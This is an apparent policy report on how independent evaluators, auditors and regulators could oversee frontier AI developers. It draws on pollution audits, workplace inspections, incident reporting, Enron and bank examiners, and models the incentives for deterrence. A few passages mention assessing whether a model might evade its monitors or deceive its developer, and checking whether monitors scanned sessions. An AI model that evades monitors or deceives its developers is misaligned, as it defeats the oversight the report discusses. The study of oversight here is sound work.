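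- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or shop around for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
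- In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The parts support one another. Auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecked their readings. With rechecking alone, they would still have a reason to seem lenient, because the plants would decide whom to hire the next year.

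Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The table gives approximate shares calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit when rechecked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms. Some cheating continued, though. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of chimney dust readings as just under the limit, while rechecks found only 14% in that range.

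#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, independent teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

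The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Honest auditing therefore seems to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on the result.

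The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also followed the plants for only two years and warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

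### Workplace inspections

Government inspectors don't depend on the businesses they inspect for future contracts, so studies of their inspections test whether an outside check improves safety at all. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

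The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. Inspected firms were about as likely to survive as uninspected ones, and their employment and payroll grew at about the same pace. The estimate for sales is much less certain, because the data are compatible with a fall of about 8% or a rise of about 9%.

The study was slightly weaker than a true randomised trial. The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have its list of candidates, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" in its review. It also notes that inspectors had some discretion over whether to visit a chosen firm.

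Studies of the federal inspection programme, which targets workplaces with high injury rates, had larger samples or true random assignment. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises a trial by Johnson, Levine and Toffel, who later published a fuller analysis of the programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports another trial, which a separate team ran for the Department of Labor.

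| Study | Sample | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected firms in California and 409 matched firms | 9.4% fewer |
| Arnold Ventures | 13,251 workplaces in a federal lottery, 2001–2010 | 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces over four years (p = 0.07) |
| Johnson and colleagues | The same federal programme | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
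| Peto and colleagues | 2,520 federal worksites, 2011–2014 | None that was statistically significant |

The two analyses of the federal lottery differ partly because they cover different periods. In addition, 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected later anyway, and the lower figure doesn't adjust for this. The null result from the 2011–2014 trial shows only that any effect was probably too small for that trial to detect. Together, the studies suggest that an inspection prevents between a few percent and a tenth of injuries. This benefit is modest, but worth the cost of about $3,400 per federal inspection.

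#### Two misleading comparisons

In testimony to Congress on the California study, Levine (2012) described two mistakes that apply directly to AI developers. One is crediting an inspection for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Injuries at a workplace usually fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not anyone inspects it, so an inspection prompted by a serious accident may get credit for the drop. Similarly, an AI developer could get credit for improving if its models cause fewer incidents in the year after a major break-in, even if the number would have fallen anyway.

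The other mistake is to credit a voluntary programme for its members' low injury rates. Federal regulators run one for workplaces with good safety records, and its members have injury rates far below average. Levine asks his audience to imagine 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, and to suppose that the methods do nothing. Some firms will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those firms will qualify to join. The programme's members will then look safer than other firms, and their injuries will have fallen since they adopted its methods. Similarly, developers who volunteer for outside evaluation may have been more careful to begin with.

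### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

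The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power to punish anyone, took over the collection of reports. NASA still runs the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding.

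Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report incidents to NASA, whose analysts can call back with questions before they remove the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

There is good evidence that people learn from the aviation incident reports NASA collects. NASA alerts whoever can fix a particular hazard, such as a confusing chart or runway marking, and publishes the anonymised reports for anyone to study. Evidence that the reporting system reduced deaths is much weaker. Fatal airline accidents became far rarer in the decades after it began, but airlines also installed ground-proximity warnings and collision-avoidance equipment and improved their training over that period. The system covered the whole country from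 the start, so there is no comparison group.

NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and the legal protection gives pilots a particular reason to report mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway, such as flying at the wrong altitude. The number of reports is therefore only a minimum for how often a problem occurs.

### Incident reports in hospitals

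Hospitals copied much of this approach, and researchers have compared their reports with what happened to patients. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen and colleagues (2011) examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Their methods together found 393 cases of harm, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had captured four of them.

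A 2012 investigation by the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report. AI companies should expect the same problem if they ask staff to report "incidents" without giving examples.

Hospital studies also show that a higher count of reported errors can be a good sign. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units found more recorded medication errors in units with better leadership and working relationships, which she attributed to nurses there feeling safer admitting mistakes. Eight units are a small sample, but *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) analysed nearly six million reports from England and also found that counts were a poor guide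 to safety. It found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate.

Incident reports have helped hospital staff recognise particular dangers, such as drugs with similar packaging, but there is little good evidence that general reporting systems reduce harm overall. Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's collection of reports more successfully than its investigations. That seems right, because collecting thousands of reports mostly creates paperwork if a hospital investigates few of them.

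### Peer review among nuclear operators

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in that it has few operators and an accident at one can damage them all. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before one did at Three Mile Island, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island's operators. The institute's teams, which include staff from other companies, regularly inspect each plant and grade it confidentially. Chief executives hear how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer has used the grades in setting premiums.

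Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the following years. But every American nuclear operator joined, and the government tightened its rules in the same period, so the trend doesn't show how much peer review contributed. The reviews also didn't prevent a serious lapse at Davis-Besse itself, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

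### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. These employees know the designs better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020).

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service the following year with new flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, as well as weak government oversight. The pressure also affected officials whom Boeing did not pay. The investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing",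 according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In a separate survey, FAA employees said they believed that management cared more about helping the industry achieve its goals.

The survey behind the 39% figure covered Boeing's representatives in general, not only those who worked on the 737 MAX, and an employee can feel pressure without approving anything unsafe. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that the committee's majority staff wrote the investigation's report, so it was not bipartisan. Even so, when nearly two in five of the people certifying aircraft report undue pressure, someone outside the company should investigate immediately. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure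 on these staff, but only in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes.

An embedded evaluator such as METR is more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because its staff don't work for the developer. But a developer's own safety staff, whose judgements often decide whether a model is ready, are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. An outside evaluator could survey the safety staff anonymously every few months about whether anyone has pressured them to change a finding. The survey would cost very little and might give a warning years before anything else did.

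### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000. About $25 million was for auditing its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts and losses, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had by then destroyed many documents about their work for Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm.)

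Enron's audit fee alone was a large sum to lose, although the standard explanation for the failure is the consulting fees. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so the firm could easily have afforded to drop the client. But the partners in charge of the Enron account depended on it for their careers. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. An evaluator's independence can therefore fail within one team even if the organisation has many clients.

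Research on other companies is mixed on whether consulting fees corrupt audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found signs of more aggressive accounting at companies that paid their auditors more for other services. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that such fees did not make auditors less likely to warn that a client might fail. Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is a sensible precaution, but those companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

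Andersen was one of only five giant accounting firms, and its reputation was its main asset. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in such a concentrated market, where in theory they should protect their reputations carefully, but conclude from recent American experience that this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. After Enron, Congress placed auditors of public companies under a new body that can investigate and fine them, and restricted the other services they can sell to their audit clients. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had argued for this.

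### Whether frontier AI can meet the same conditions

Frontier AI differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in three ways, each of which causes a separate problem. It has perhaps half a dozen leading developers instead of hundreds of plants, a few qualified evaluators instead of dozens of audit firms, and no agreed unit of safety, whereas Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant.

With so few developers, an experiment like Gujarat's could prove very little. Suppose regulators chose three of six developers at random for stricter audits. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so even the clearest possible result, in which all three audited developers improved more than the other three, would occur by chance one time in 20. Researchers could learn more by running experiments within companies, for example by choosing at random which training runs receive an outside check and comparing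 how many faults reach later stages.

The shortage of evaluators makes random assignment less useful too. If only two organisations can assess whether a model might evade its monitors, a developer can predict which one it will get. An evaluator also needs weeks to learn a company's systems. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields might stay with a client for more than a year. A long fixed term that the developer can't cut short would keep much of the benefit of random assignment, because the evaluator could write a harsh report without losing its place.

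The hardest problem is the lack of a settled measure. Two engineers who measure dust from the same chimney ten days apart can expect roughly similar results, but two evaluators who assess whether a model is likely to deceive its developer may use different tests and disagree for good reasons. Their disagreement wouldn't show that either was dishonest. A second team can still recheck narrower facts, such as how often a fixed set of attacks gets past a saved version of the model, or whether the developer's monitors scanned the sessions the developer says they did.

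Rechecking also has to be more frequent than in Gujarat. Each reading there had a 20% chance of being rechecked, so an auditor who falsified ten had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an evaluator who writes one report a year would go unchecked in four years out of five. Rechecking a random sample of the claims in every report would be better.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Can frontier AI meet it? |
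|---|---|---|
| Random or central assignment | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat; Enron chose its auditor | Partly. Someone other than the developer could assign evaluators for fixed terms, but from a very short list |
| Independent pay | Part of the same package; Andersen's partners depended on Enron's fees | Yes. A few developers could pay into a common fund fairly easily, if they agreed or a law required it |
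| Rechecking | Part of the same package, with a 20% chance for each reading | Yes for narrow, repeatable results; not yet for overall judgements of safety. The second team would need the same confidential access |
| Sanctions | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution most | Partly. Regulators can punish clear false statements, but without an agreed limit they will struggle to punish an unsafe model. Banning a dishonest evaluator could remove much of the available expertise |
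| Protection for reporters | Pilots report to NASA, which can't punish them; many hospital staff don't report | Partly. An outside body could take reports and companies could promise not to punish honest mistakes, but removing names may not hide who reported a problem that only one small team knew about |

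## Choosing between company arrangements and oversight of the whole sector

In Gujarat, the state ordered the audits and punished the dirtiest plants, while private firms took the measurements. Governments and private evaluators could divide the oversight of frontier AI in the same way. The main alternatives are to let developers keep choosing their own evaluators, to use a regulator's own inspectors, or to require developers to publish unaudited information.

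### Evaluators chosen by the company

Supporters of voluntary evaluation argue mainly that it can be set up and changed faster than law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI models that, in four years, have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access 33 days after Amodei promised embedded evaluators, while Illinois's audit duty starts nearly eighteen months after the state enacted it. The parties to a private agreement can also change terms that work badly without waiting for a legislature.

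Amodei also argues that good practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Altman quickly promised to match the embedded evaluators, which fits this account, though OpenAI's eventual terms were narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Amodei evidently doesn't think example is enough, because he also wants governments to require embedded evaluators.

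Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. One reply is that invited evaluators can still be blunt, as METR was when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR takes no money from developers and has an unusually strong reputation, so its frankness is weak evidence of what a smaller evaluator would risk.

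Evaluators have tried to protect themselves with AEF-1, the standard of minimum working conditions that Transluce will use at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A better standard could close those gaps. He also says the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. No standard can fix this while the developer decides whom to invite back.

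Voluntary evaluation also lacks reliable funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Their obvious customers are the companies they evaluate.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because they don't think governments alone have enough technical skill or can adapt quickly enough. To keep the auditors honest, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

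They would also create tiers of accreditation and endorsements for particular specialities, so that clients don't mistake a good biosecurity team for a general auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. These rules would deal with several of Bak-Coleman's complaints. How auditors should be paid is less settled, and Brundage and colleagues say only that alternatives to making auditors depend on their clients for income need urgent study.

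In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues make a related proposal for a permanent board that would keep updating audit methods as AI changes. They argue that simply publishing more standards does harm because the standards contradict one another and are ignored. The board would decide what a good audit involves, whereas the auditor of auditors would check that firms carry one out. One organisation could do both jobs, but it might then be slow to admit that auditors had followed its standard and still missed something serious.

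Neither body would have power over the developer. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argues that auditors' recommendations need the backing of regulatory authority to improve safety. It warns that audits can otherwise create false confidence or help a company look safer than it is. Apollo would gain business from compulsory audits, but its argument is sound, because an accreditor could ban a careless auditor but could not take an unsafe model off the market.

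Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to put pressure on developers without creating a new regulator. Governments could buy AI only from audited developers, and could require them to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. This might work well on a developer that wants defence contracts, but would have little effect on one that sells mainly to consumers.

### Inspectors who work for a regulator

Public inspectors don't depend on the developer for future contracts, and a legislature can give them the right to enter premises, demand records and order repairs. Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. Anthropic credits its government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

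The usual objection to sector-wide oversight is that a regulator would struggle to hire experts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A regulator that can't match private-sector salaries might end up with inspectors who don't understand what they are reading. But CAISI and UK AISI found serious flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, which suggests that small public teams can do good work if they have access. It is much less certain that a regulator could staff permanent teams at six companies.

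Hatheway also objects to government review that has no consequences. She was writing about a White House plan that would have given officials early access to models but perhaps no power to block them. Officials with no power to act would be little better placed than METR, and perhaps worse if they couldn't publish.

A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued 50 years ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic gave some recent grounds for this worry when it shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. Zvi judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. Capture is a weaker argument for voluntary evaluation, though, because the company writes the terms of that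 evaluation from the start.

#### Bank examiners

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites supervisors embedded in banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced METR's access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

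Bank examiners and METR's evaluators have fairly similar access, since both read internal documents and talk to staff, but their powers are very different. The Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, explains that examiners who find a weakness can force the bank to correct it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions that Anthropic thinks external evaluators should meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. They don't include the power to order corrections. A bank also can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic could presumably end its agreement with METR.

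Unlike American bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank are normally confidential by law, METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, subject to redactions. But it can't give orders as examiners can, so it has to rely on publicity.

Hughes wants Congress to set up a public office with examiners at every frontier developer. The examiners would run a version of the annual stress tests for large banks, using scenarios the company had not seen, and staff would have to show that they could override the system or shut it down. Such a drill could be very useful, since OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint when it shut down its research model in July. Hughes would also move lead examiners to a different company every three years to stop them from getting too close to the one they examine. The limit at one American bank regulator is five years.

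Two Wharton professors have proposed an AI supervisor funded by industry fees, with leaders confirmed by the Senate and expert staff protected from daily political pressure. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, replies that bank examiners didn't prevent the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic. Silicon Valley Bank is an even stronger example of failed supervision. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time.

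Hughes acknowledges that supervisors have sometimes identified a danger without acting effectively. This is a strong argument for deadlines and for examiners willing to use their powers, but a poor one for evaluators without such powers, who would have been even less able to make the bank act.

### Disclosure without an audit

Required disclosure costs little and does not require evaluators, who are scarce. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can read what a developer publishes, and an attorney general can later compare it with what the company knew. Lawmakers can also require disclosure from every large developer at once.

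Brundage and colleagues reply that many important details are legitimately secret, and that readers need expert help with much of the rest. Readers also can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. The New Indian Express notes that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Disclosure therefore works best for events that leave evidence outside the company, such as the July attack, where Hugging Face could have contradicted a false account. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for a false account of its training.

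The table compares the designs, assuming that lawmakers write the compulsory ones reasonably well.

| | Company chooses evaluators | Supervised private auditors | Regulator inspects | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that volunteer, on subjects they accept | Every developer the law names | Every developer the law names | Every developer the law names, on listed subjects |
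| Access | Sometimes deep, but the company can refuse or withdraw it | Set by law or a common standard | The right to demand records | Published documents |
| Expertise | High, in very few organisations | High, from the same small pool | Strong on national security; hard to hire elsewhere | Whatever readers have |
| Speed | Weeks to start | Slow to set up, then regular | Slow to set up, then fast if staff are on site | Fast once the law applies |
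| Independence | Weak while the company decides on renewal | Depends on who assigns and pays auditors | No client to please, but politicians may interfere | The company reports on itself |
| Sanctions | Publicity | Bans for bad auditors; a regulator must punish developers | Orders and fines, possibly a block on release | Fines for missing or false statements |
| Risk of capture | The company already sets the terms | Auditors please clients; the industry shapes standards | Inspectors may want jobs in the industry; companies lobby | Companies lobby for vague duties |

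Supervised private auditing has the fewest serious weaknesses, provided that someone can also punish developers. But the auditors' supervisor needs expert public staff to recognise a bad audit, so this design still requires some of the government expertise that its supporters hoped to do without.

### When complying pays

A simple model helps explain why the sanctions row matters so much. A company that cares only about money gains by complying with a rule when

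cost of complying < chance of detection × chance that detection leads to a sanction × size of the sanction.

Suppose complying would cost a developer $40 million, mostly because it would delay a release by a few weeks. All figures in this example are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Chance of a sanction after detection | Sanction | Expected penalty | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
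| Shallow review | 20% | 5% | $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Same review, much deeper access | 80% | 5% | $100 million | $4 million | No |
| Huge fine, almost no detection | 1% | 50% | $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Moderate sanction, regular enforcement | 60% | 50% | $200 million | $60 million | Yes |

Deeper access makes detection four times as likely but adds only $3 million to the expected penalty, because detected violations rarely lead to sanctions. With detection at 80% and the same $100 million sanction, complying would be cheaper than violating the rules only if more than half of all detected violations led to a sanction. The $2 billion fine fails because the company expects not to be caught, and no fine would be large enough if there were no chance of detection.

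Even if detection and punishment were certain, California's penalties, capped at $1 million per violation, would exceed a $40 million cost only if a court counted more than 40 violations.

Publicity can also work as a sanction. If a critical report would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, and an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding the problem and a 90% chance of publishing it, the expected loss is $72 million. The developer then complies without any regulator. But if the developer can usually block publication, so that the chance of publishing falls to 10%, the expected loss is $8 million. This is the strongest argument for the terms METR has at Anthropic, and a good reason to object to terms that require the developer's approval to publish.

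In the model, a company that complies is never punished. Tests of AI models aren't reliable enough to guarantee that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the settings tested. In the last row of the table, a company that breaks the rule has a 30% chance of a sanction. If a company that follows the rule still had a 15% chance of being wrongly punished, complying would lower its expected penalty by only $30 million, which is less than the cost of complying. Tests that lead to fewer wrongful punishments can therefore strengthen deterrence even if they catch no more violators.

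The model also leaves out sincere concern for safety, which may lead staff to hold back an AI system even when no rule requires it. It omits the company's direct losses from an accident, and includes damage to its reputation only if someone adds that to the sanction. It holds the probabilities fixed, although a regulator may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine and a company may work harder to hide a violation when the fine is large. Executives would also be guessing at all of these numbers.

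### Paying auditors to look hard

Auditors respond to incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a government that wants careful auditing but can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn their peers the most.

In the main example, careful auditing costs one unit more than careless auditing. A careful auditor detects unsafe work 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work. The interesting cases are those where society prefers caution but a company gains from taking risks unless its auditor is careful.

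The government could pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. But companies behave well when they see a careful auditor, so a careful auditor catches nobody and ends up with −1, while a careless one earns 0. Auditors learn to stop investing in careful audits, and companies go back to taking risks. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because a careful auditor still wouldn't collect it.

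Alternatively, the government could pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from any who let an unsafe company through. A careful auditor with a well-behaved client then earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A careless auditor's client takes risks, so that auditor loses the payment and earns 0. Careful auditing becomes the better choice because the government pays for deterrence even when the auditor finds nothing wrong.

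The payment still fails if companies take risks regardless of who audits them. In the model, an auditor then keeps the money with a probability of only 0.6², or 36%, apparently because it has to catch both competing companies. Careful auditing therefore loses about 0.57 units (1.2 × 0.36 − 1). The payment would have to exceed roughly 2.8 units to make careful auditing worthwhile, but a payment that large also attracts careful auditors where the risks are low, and they slow down harmless projects.

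Bova finds that private auditors paid in this way balance safety against needless delay better than a government that regulates companies directly. That supports Brundage and colleagues, but the result depends on the government eventually learning which auditors missed something. For frontier AI, the government would often learn this from an incident, so compulsory incident reporting would help it supervise auditors as well as developers. The benefits are also smaller when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, and there are only about half a dozen leading frontier developers.

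The number of problems an evaluator finds is a poor measure of its work, because an evaluator that prevents misconduct may have little to report.

### Developers who decline

The model assumes that the government can require every company to hire an auditor before deploying an advanced system. Under voluntary evaluation, developers can decline, and those that do may be the ones that most need checking.

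In a hypothetical sector of six developers, five are careful and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The sixth is reckless and has a 10% chance. The expected total is 0.15 accidents a year. If outside evaluation halves a developer's risk, a voluntary scheme that the reckless developer declines to join would reduce the total by only a sixth, to 0.125. Evaluating all six would reduce it to 0.075.

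Supporters of voluntary action would answer that a developer will find it embarrassing to refuse once most of its rivals have agreed. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's plan within 48 hours. But endorsing a plan is much easier than letting an evaluator read internal records, and a developer whose customers care mainly about price may not mind the embarrassment.

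A law can compel domestic developers and, to some extent, foreign ones that want to sell in the country. It has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's parameters online for anyone to download. Evaluators can still test such a model without permission, as METR has done with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but they can't see how the developer trained it or what happened when the developer's own staff used it. Checking that would take an agreement between governments, which Amodei also proposes and expects to be much harder to reach.
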